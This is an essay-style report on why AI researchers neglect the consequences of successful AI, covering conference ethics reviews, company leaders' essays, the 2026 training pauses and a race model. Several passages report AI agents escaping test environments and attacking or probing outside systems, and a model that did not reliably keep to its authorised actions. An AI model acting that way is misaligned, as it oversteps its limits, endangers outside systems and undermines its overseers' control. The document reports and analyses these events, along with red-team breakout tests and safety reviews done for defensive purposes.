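ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews even when it rejects a paper, so outsiders can follow what authors do after a reviewer ticks that box. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,498 flagged submissions. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, probably in part because the conference grew. Of all the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later versions of these and confirmed 446 by reading each one alongside the original submission.

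They then found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. In 217 cases they saw no relevant change. In another 153 the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a passage on limitations. The authors had changed the research itself or the way they handled it in only 76 cases (17%). Some had added safety tests, obtained consent or removed identifying details.

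The true effect of the flags could be larger. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss projects whose authors gave up because of a flag. Their search looked for similar titles, authors and abstracts, so it was more likely to miss projects that had changed a lot. It also left out the flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes to get in. But some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes without a flag, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case the authors were right to leave their work alone.

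The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but left those concessions out of the next version. In most of these cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. Three of the 25 authors the team invited agreed to an interview. One said reviews serve "mostly to filter out papers", and another called peer review "really about an editorial process".

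Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flags, so that concerns are not lost when the reviewers change. They also want conferences to carry out an ethics review before researchers collect data and run experiments.

### Stanford's condition for funding

Stanford had already begun asking about consequences earlier, before releasing grant money. In 2020 it set up the Ethics and Society Review for researchers seeking grants from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants describe the risks their project could pose to society, who might be harmed and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines comments on the statement and may ask for changes, and the funder releases the money only after the researchers have completed the process. Unlike institutional review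 boards, this panel considers how the results might affect society.

According to Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a submission to the National Science Foundation, the review had by then covered more than 160 proposals, 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. The most common risks were bias (80% of the institute's projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%).

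One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily went back to the panel. The review's staff then began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. In this case, a question on a form led to months of thought about a danger the researchers had not seen at the start, though Stanford HAI presumably chose one of its best cases.

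The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. The review's founders surveyed and interviewed researchers who had gone through it, of whom 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project and all were willing to do it again. These answers deserve some caution, because people who depend on a programme for money have a reason to speak well of it, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new dataset to one more sentence in the plan. The 58% is also not comparable with the 17% at ICLR, where outsiders compared documents. Still, the Stanford approach can reasonably be expected to produce more change, since applicants want the grant and have not yet done the work.

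Such a review would be hard to extend to the whole field. The Stanford panel coached the teams behind about 160 proposals over several years, while NeurIPS received more than 9,000 papers in 2020 alone. Stanford HAI therefore suggested that the NSF, which already asks applicants how their work might benefit society, also ask about potential harm and add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels. Stanford HAI has kept its own requirement, and for its *2026 Seed Grants*, worth up to $75,000 each, one page of a three-page proposal had to be an ethics and society statement.

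### Tools for foreseeing harm

Many of the researchers Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed did not feel qualified to assess the broader impact of their work, and 92% said examples would have helped. Carolyn Ashurst and others had published an unofficial guide for NeurIPS authors in 2020, with sample statements, guiding questions and an "Impact Stack" for thinking through a technology's effects layer by layer.

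*BLIP* (2024) describes a more ambitious aid, a website that uses language-processing software to collect, summarise and sort undesirable consequences of digital technologies. In one study, computer science researchers who used the catalogue considered more consequences, and more varied ones, than when they relied on what they already knew or searched online. In another, six researchers used it to look for problems with their own projects. All six found several relevant consequences, in less than 15 minutes on average, and they could act on some of them immediately.

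These results suggest that ignorance is part of the problem and that reducing it takes fairly little effort. But a longer list of possible harms is not necessarily a better one, and six people are too few to show how often such a list would lead someone to change a project. A catalogue of known consequences is also less useful for thinking about machines far more capable than any people have used so far.

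### Objections and replies

One respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault predicted that the statements would become "pro forma", because authors would look to previous years' papers for inspiration. Ashurst and colleagues partly agreed, since the conference had made the statement compulsory without setting any standard for it, which in many ways encouraged authors to do the minimum. But they argued that one year, with little guidance or warning, was too short a trial, and that some authors had used the opportunity well. That defence was fair in 2021 but is weaker now that the ICLR study has covered flags from five years of reviews and found that most authors who resubmitted left the research unchanged.

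Critics also doubt that computer scientists have the training to foresee social effects or to judge other people's predictions. Some have suggested that the statements would be closer to "speculative fiction". NeurIPS and Stanford both dealt with this by bringing in people with other expertise, and Nishi and colleagues recommend matching reviewers more closely to the subject of the paper. *Atomist or Holist?* defends the statements, arguing that data scientists can no longer presume their research will do more good than harm. If so, researchers who lack the training still need to consider the effects of their work, with help from people who have it.

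Theorists object that they can't know how anyone will use their work. In 27 of the statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, researchers gave the theoretical nature of their work as a reason for seeing no consequences, or at least no harmful or ethical ones. In another 30, they acknowledged that their work was theoretical but described possible effects anyway. In one of these, they suggested that their results could help people design tools to stop leaks of private information. So theorists can often name a plausible use, though this doesn't mean they can foresee how people will use their work.

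Russell's question avoids this difficulty, because a theorist can consider what would follow if the whole field succeeded without predicting who will use a particular theorem. But the NeurIPS rule of 2020 and the checklist question that replaced it covered only the effects of an author's own work. The inventor of a slightly faster training method could honestly answer that it had no foreseeable consequences for society, and so could the researchers who wrote thousands of other papers that together brought general-purpose AI closer.

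## What the leading AI companies have said and done about success

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both write openly about building systems that will surpass people. Unlike the inventor of a slightly faster training method, they can't say that general-purpose AI is somebody else's concern. Their leaders discuss the consequences at length, and in 2026 both companies held back work on their most advanced models.

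This record may show that the companies now pay more attention to consequences than academic AI researchers do. Or it may show that they focus mainly on how their systems behave, usually after something has gone wrong, and do not question the goal itself. Deciding between these readings requires comparing what the companies publish with what they promise and do.

### What their leaders have written

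Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written several long essays about a world with very capable AI, including "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended that essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

In a later post on X, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length, Amodei said that his January essay has a whole section on AI-driven tyranny and also discusses the danger of AI companies usurping power. In an earlier essay on AI's benefits, he had suggested that AI could help citizens resolve conflicts and find compromises. He considers it an obvious implication that people should keep making the political decisions. This expresses what he wants but leaves open whether people could keep that authority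 once machines did most of the work that gives them influence.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared governments, which react slowly, to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, summed up Amodei's remedies as testing, taxes, safeguards for civil liberties and a more capable state. According to a summary on the website BestHub, Amodei also warned that AI could give corporations state-like powers. He wanted a domestic ban on fully autonomous weapons and strong AI assistance for people when their government acts against them.

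Taxation, civil liberties and the balance between companies and states go well beyond technical safety. They belong to post-success analysis, which hardly appears at the leading machine learning conferences. At Anthropic, Amodei (2026) names serious economic disruption as one of AI's risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and refers readers to economic scenarios from the Anthropic Institute.

The first reading has some merit, but the comparison is uneven. Economists and political scientists at universities also study these questions, but they don't publish at machine learning conferences. In his essays, Amodei argues for policies, and he runs one of the companies he warns about. The difference is much smaller in research papers, where the companies devoted only a somewhat larger share to safety than leading universities did.

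On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Altman and Brockman proposed two rules for the industry, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first would limit how far machines may exceed people, though the limit could rise over time. The second would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. The limit would apply even to a system that did exactly what its makers intended, because they thought people might still be unable to control a perfectly aligned AI that was far beyond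 human understanding. Russell had similarly argued in 2022 that solving the technical safety problem might not be enough.

OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and decided to publish its own progress, although competitors could learn from it.

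Perplexity is useful for comparing two models on the same text, but it doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people at research, persuasion or running an organisation, which is what the proposed limit concerns. The other evaluations would have to measure that, and people would still have to agree on where to set the limit. Altman wrote on X that "society" would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming. He didn't say which institution would decide, and he admitted that the idea was high-level and that its details would matter a lot. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that he and Brockman did not think the decision belonged to the laboratories alone.

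### Commitments

OpenAI has been more exact about what it wants to build than about its limit on superintelligence, which is still, in Altman's words, a high-level idea. In "Research acceleration", a September 2026 post, the company set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Such a system could set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted, so the target is relevant to Russell's question even if the system could do little outside research.

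In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change gives outsiders less protection in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. A company could reasonably reply that pausing alone achieves little if its rivals continue.

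### Calls to "pace the frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people signed it at launch, nearly half of them from Anthropic, and the number soon passed 1,200. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, so concern extended beyond the safety teams. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

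The signatories said they were acting because the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political ways to control the pace of that work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause, and that they thought no company or country could slow down alone. Signing required little of them, since they asked governments to act and promised nothing themselves.

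AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Someone can support pacing in this sense and still want that AI to be built eventually.

Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in his essay of 12 September. He wrote that companies must slow down the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because over the summer AI agents had escaped from their test environments and attacked or probed outside systems. He feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that were just as badly aligned could take over much of the internet.

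Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this, because some forms of cooperation might break competition law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

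He also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are informative enough that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what anyone would do with the extra time, but most of the work he proposes is technical. He mentions public deliberation as a further benefit.

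Other company heads mostly agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms and saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that progress should be slower. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and didn't want a handful of companies to control the technology. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, did not commit to any policy.

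David Sacks and some AI commentators questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Anthropic could be right even though it is an interested party, and outside evaluators would make its claims easier to check. According to Amodei, they had started work at Anthropic by November. But their job is to find out whether a company keeps its safety commitments and whether its models are aligned, which doesn't require them to consider whether the company should be building superintelligence.

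### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused work twice after the summer's incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company suspended frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety. The company stopped training its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. According to its post "Path to Astra", OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

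OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments to find flaws it could fix. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

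OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Altman had expected the shift towards safety to require sacrifices, and he and Brockman later said the September pause had required real ones. They were also frustrated at making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards. Still, the two pauses in training lasted about four weeks in total, which is short compared with the year and a half left before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The shelved release may have cost OpenAI more than the pauses, since customers pay for released models.

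Anthropic's delay was longer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the decision was proactive and did not follow a security incident. This makes the delay the clearest counterexample to the view that the companies act only after something has gone wrong, although Amodei had written in September that every company should behave as if the summer's worst incident had happened to it.

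Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were to follow, including leaders of capability work. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

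Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, Anthropic voluntarily did something very similar. Its shares were publicly traded by then, so new investors would bear part of the cost. But Amodei called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and they don't oblige the company to do the same next time.

He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. This directly addresses the automation of AI research. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude helps it build the next one faster, and that Claude had produced more than 90% of September's additions to the company's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

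Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the offer of a two-week wait per generation extremely small. He supposed that Claude might take six more generations to reach a dangerous level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei himself seems to think two weeks is too short, since he wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work. Amodei presented the two-week wait as a first small step.

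Both companies spent their pauses on security and on the behaviour of their models, and decided when to resume on the same basis. The second reading fits their conduct well in this respect. Neither waited for economists to study the effects on employment or for the public to say what it wanted, even though Amodei had listed public deliberation among the reasons for slowing down.

### Whether to build it

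In November the companies' leaders came closer to arguing about the goal itself. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Mills's sources described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this account and said the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

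Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written a few days earlier that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people have long defended autocracy as faster or more decisive than democracy, and that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI.

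His earlier remarks are less clear-cut. The Straits Times recalled that he told The New York Times in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in some safety-critical cases, and that he predicted in late 2024 that AI systems would be leaders who gave people orders. Predicting this does not mean he endorsed it, and Amodei distinguishes between AI running the world and AI driving a car or designing a drug. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) makes the same distinction but observes that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate the two. For example, a system that decides which patients a hospital treats first is doing a job and also exercising authority over people.

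Leaders of these companies have publicly examined the goal, asking how much authority people should keep and how much smarter than people machines should become. Both are among the questions Russell wanted his field to discuss. But the leaders raised them in posts and essays that also defend their companies against competitors and critics.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the lack of easy answers about AI's risks once left him with the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risks depended on people's choices, so how to build AI mattered as well as whether to build it. He still thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came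 to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts that careful work will make AI turn out well without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But Amodei's confidence that AI can be built safely depends on the same methods working on systems far more capable than people, which is disputed.

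Some politicians reject the goal outright. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei would instead let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He left the values of those thresholds to a qualified agency. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. Outsiders can't tell how much either company's promise to stop would restrain it until somebody specifies what evidence would show that humanity was about to lose control.

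## Explanations for the priority of capability work

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have written at length about what success might bring, and their companies continue to build towards it. So the priority of capability work can't be due only to a failure to think of Russell's question. Computer scientists told interviewers that consequences matter but admitted that they rarely think about them. A good explanation also has to account for why technical safety research has grown quickly at the leading machine learning conferences while post-success analysis hardly appears there.

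### Rewards for results that can be measured

Do and colleagues, who interviewed 20 computer scientists, blame much of the neglect on academic practices that favour fast progress and publications. A researcher needs papers to get a job or a promotion, and reviewers mostly judge papers on their technical results. Time spent studying social effects delays the next paper and rarely helps it get accepted. One professor said broader impact statements felt like a formality people went through to get publications. A doctoral student said most reviewers don't seriously consider broader impacts when deciding whether to accept a paper.

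Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, also contribute to the priority of capability work. Casper and colleagues point out that benchmarks guide progress in AI but often measure real-world effects poorly, because they have to be simple and portable. A developer can fairly easily train a language model to stop making hostile statements about a group of people, and the improvement will show up on a test. The model may still associate that group with more negative words and ideas, which is harder to detect and so easier to neglect.

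If rewards explain the pattern, researchers should analyse consequences only when doing so produces experiments and scores. The conference counts fit this well, since interpretability, where researchers can test methods on real models, had far more papers than policy, strategy and forecasting. The behaviour of ICLR authors fits even better, because they often made ethical concessions while their scores were at stake and dropped them afterwards. At Stanford, where grant money depended on an ethics review, many researchers said the review had influenced their projects.

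But reviewers are researchers too, so the rewards partly reflect what the field already valued. The explanation also accounts less well for professors with secure jobs, few of whom have written about the consequences of success even though they could do so without risking their jobs.

### Industry's hold on the field

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that companies were gaining control of the computing power, large datasets and skilled people that AI research needs most. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out". The table shows some of the changes the three researchers measured.

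| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs going into industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that industry, alone or with universities, held the leading benchmark result | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

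Industry has kept its lead in building models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts industry's share of notable models at over 90% and finds that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. But the flow of PhDs may have reversed. According to BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and "all entered academia". This can hardly be true of every new PhD and probably refers only to the increase, but it is still a reason not to treat 70% as the current figure.

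Companies can steer the field by choosing whom to hire and which projects get computing time. Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding that private-sector researchers specialise in methods that need a lot of data and computing, and do less work on AI's social and ethical implications. Other researchers then follow, since papers with company involvement receive about twice as many citations, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Strauss and colleagues add that companies have a reason not to look too hard for harm. A damaging finding could hurt sales or attract regulators, and only the companies have the full logs of what users do.

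Safety and reliability made up a somewhat larger share of companies' generative AI papers than of universities', although this explanation implies that companies should study consequences less. The explanation fits the choice of topics better, because companies largely left bias and ethics to universities. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a large majority of computer science professors had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them, according to research cited by Casper and colleagues.

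A bigger problem for the commercial explanation is that AI researchers were already neglecting the consequences of success decades before companies dominated the field. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain much either, because an essay on politics after general-purpose AI can be written without any. Academics who can no longer afford to train large models have a good reason to turn to such subjects, yet the share of AI research that deals with society showed no clear rise between 2014 and 2024.

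### A race to build the first AI

Jacob Coxon spent three years doing pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in September that he had accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Competition could lead developers to neglect dangers they understand, because each fears that a careful company would lose to a careless one.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

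A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

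Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth *s* on average and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains the team *se*. The total gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway, or ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). For two teams, this gives

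*s* = μ/(2*e*), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If a team cut its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%. This would add 0.005 to its expected payoff, but the extra danger would subtract the same amount. Lowering *e* to 0.6 leads each team to choose *s* ≈ 0.83, and the risk of disaster falls to about 17%. Adding a third team to the first example lowers *s* to 1/3 and raises the risk to 2/3.

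Competing this way leaves both teams worse off. In the first example, each can expect a payoff of 0.25 but would get 0.5 if both took full precautions. Neither can reach that result alone, because if one team took full precautions, the other would gain by taking slightly fewer.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. In the first example, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

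The model's result depends mostly on the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down, that the first AI decides everything, and that the teams can't make binding agreements. The first is doubtful for alignment training, which can also improve the product. The second fits a sudden intelligence explosion better than today's market, in which several companies sell similar AI systems at once. The model also assumes that the teams know the odds of disaster exactly. Real developers disagree about those odds, and a team that underestimates the danger will take more risk than the formula predicts.

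Anthropic's revised policy fits the model, because it reportedly made any pause depend on having a significant lead, much as in the public version of the race. The pauses of 2026 fit less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic held back work without any agreement that bound their rivals. The pauses could still be consistent with the model if both companies felt far enough ahead to pause for a few weeks. OpenAI's decision to publish its progress would be a mistake in the model, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

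Competition between AI companies explains less about researchers outside them. No company was close to general-purpose AI when Turing, Wiener and Good wrote about it, but their colleagues still neglected the subject. The race model also concerns precautions that slow development. A company could hire ten economists to study life after general-purpose AI without delaying a training run by a day, so a race explains hurried safety work better than it explains the lack of research on what happens after success.

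### Somebody else's job

O'Donovan and colleagues saw signs of a division of moral labour in their survey, where the most common worries were about what other people might do with AI. A professor of language processing told Do and colleagues about machine learning colleagues who intended to focus on algorithms and leave social issues alone. Widder and Nafus found a similar division among engineers in companies.

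A respectable defence of this attitude is that specialisation is efficient. Someone who has spent ten years on training methods is unlikely to be good at labour economics or political science, and Good's few sentences on world government and Selfridge's paragraph on mass unemployment support this. Economists and political scientists have data on earlier technologies, methods for separating causes, and colleagues who will catch their mistakes. If they are studying the consequences of success, it hardly matters that machine learning conferences publish little about them, just as nobody expects a chemistry journal to work out how a new drug will affect hospital budgets.

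AI researchers can also get ideas from outside their field rather than producing them themselves. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, Rahtz (2017), then a young researcher in Zurich, described entering the field "unequivocally excited" and growing uneasy as he heard from economists, philosophers and the mass media. He found it somewhat overwhelming to make sense of it all. One essay can't show how common his experience was, but he did listen to other specialists, as the defence says a specialist should.

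Economists need to know what is being built, and when. Machines that do half of an accountant's work and need constant checking will affect wages very differently from machines that do all of it unsupervised for a few dollars. Only the developers can say which is coming, but they have been disclosing less about their best systems. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite research in the sociology of technology which suggests that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If so, economists who learn about AI second-hand may be more confident in their assumptions than the engineers would be.

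The defence also depends on a gap between research and use during which society can decide what to do, and that gap has narrowed. Brookings describes how a few companies have begun to erase an older division of labour between universities and industry. Ahmed et al. give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers at Google developed it in 2017, and companies put it into products almost immediately.

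Specialisation is a good reason for AI researchers to leave the economics to economists, but it doesn't justify withholding what economists need or choosing what to build without consulting anyone who studies society.

### Too early to ask

AI researchers have badly overestimated their own success before. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing report on the field for a British research council, and British funding for AI shrank. A second boom, built on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s. These downturns are known as the AI winters, and many people who know the history think they taught researchers to promise less. Asking what will happen if AI succeeds implies that it might, which is awkward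 for researchers who want to distance themselves from the field's failed promises.

This would explain why almost nobody took up Nilsson's 1984 article on income without jobs, but it doesn't explain the present. By 2024, half of the researchers in the University College London survey considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, and investors did little to discourage bold claims, yet post-success analysis remained rare at the main conferences.

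A researcher can also think that AI will eventually succeed but that it is too early to ask what happens then. The best-known version of this view comes from Andrew Ng, a former Stanford AI teacher who was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu. He told a reporter that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In the full interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he says that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that he doesn't know how anyone could work on it productively now. He was more worried about jobs, which he thought AI might destroy faster than industrialisation had.

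In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell replied that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparations will take as well as when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought the comparison with Mars was false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are investing heavily in AI. A better comparison, he wrote, would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

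Russell's argument did not depend on success being near, and he wrote in Scientific American that there were probably decades in which to plan. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had concluded from a survey of experts that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", because most respondents put it more than 25 years away. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that people should not ignore a catastrophe just because most experts think it is more than 25 years away.

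The asteroid analogy works better against Ng's point about timing than against his point about productivity. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path, but in 2015 nobody knew what general-purpose AI would look like, and some early safety work may well have been wasted. That objection has weakened as researchers have found ways to study safety problems in real systems. One of Ng's reasons, that translation programs had read far more text than any person and still translated much worse, is also out of date.

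If researchers were only waiting for the right moment, their interest should grow as success comes nearer. Interest in technical safety has grown fast, but the study of what follows success has not grown with it at the conferences. Ng no longer relies mainly on the argument about timing. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he told a US Senate forum that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped", and he still deeply disagrees with people who expect AI to cause extinction.

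### Effects that appear too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, industries depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a Royal Commission in the early days of motoring, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

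On this view, researchers neglect consequences because they can't see them yet, so we would expect them to respond once they can. Do and colleagues interviewed computer scientists and found that many had responded this way. Thirteen said an unintended effect had changed their later decisions, and three of them had abandoned a project or an idea. A language researcher said it was "extremely difficult" to predict what could go wrong before seeing a system in use. Amodei gave a similar reason for not supporting a pause in 2023. Three years later, his company had public shareholders and many more customers, so slowing down had become more costly.

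Researchers may still be able to foresee more than they think, as the six who tried the BLIP catalogue on their own projects discovered. The usual vocabulary may hide this, because calling a consequence "unintended" makes it sound as if nobody could have known. Do and colleagues recall that the sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences, but that most people now say "unintended". An engineer who builds a face recognition system may not intend it for spying on protesters, but could easily anticipate that use.

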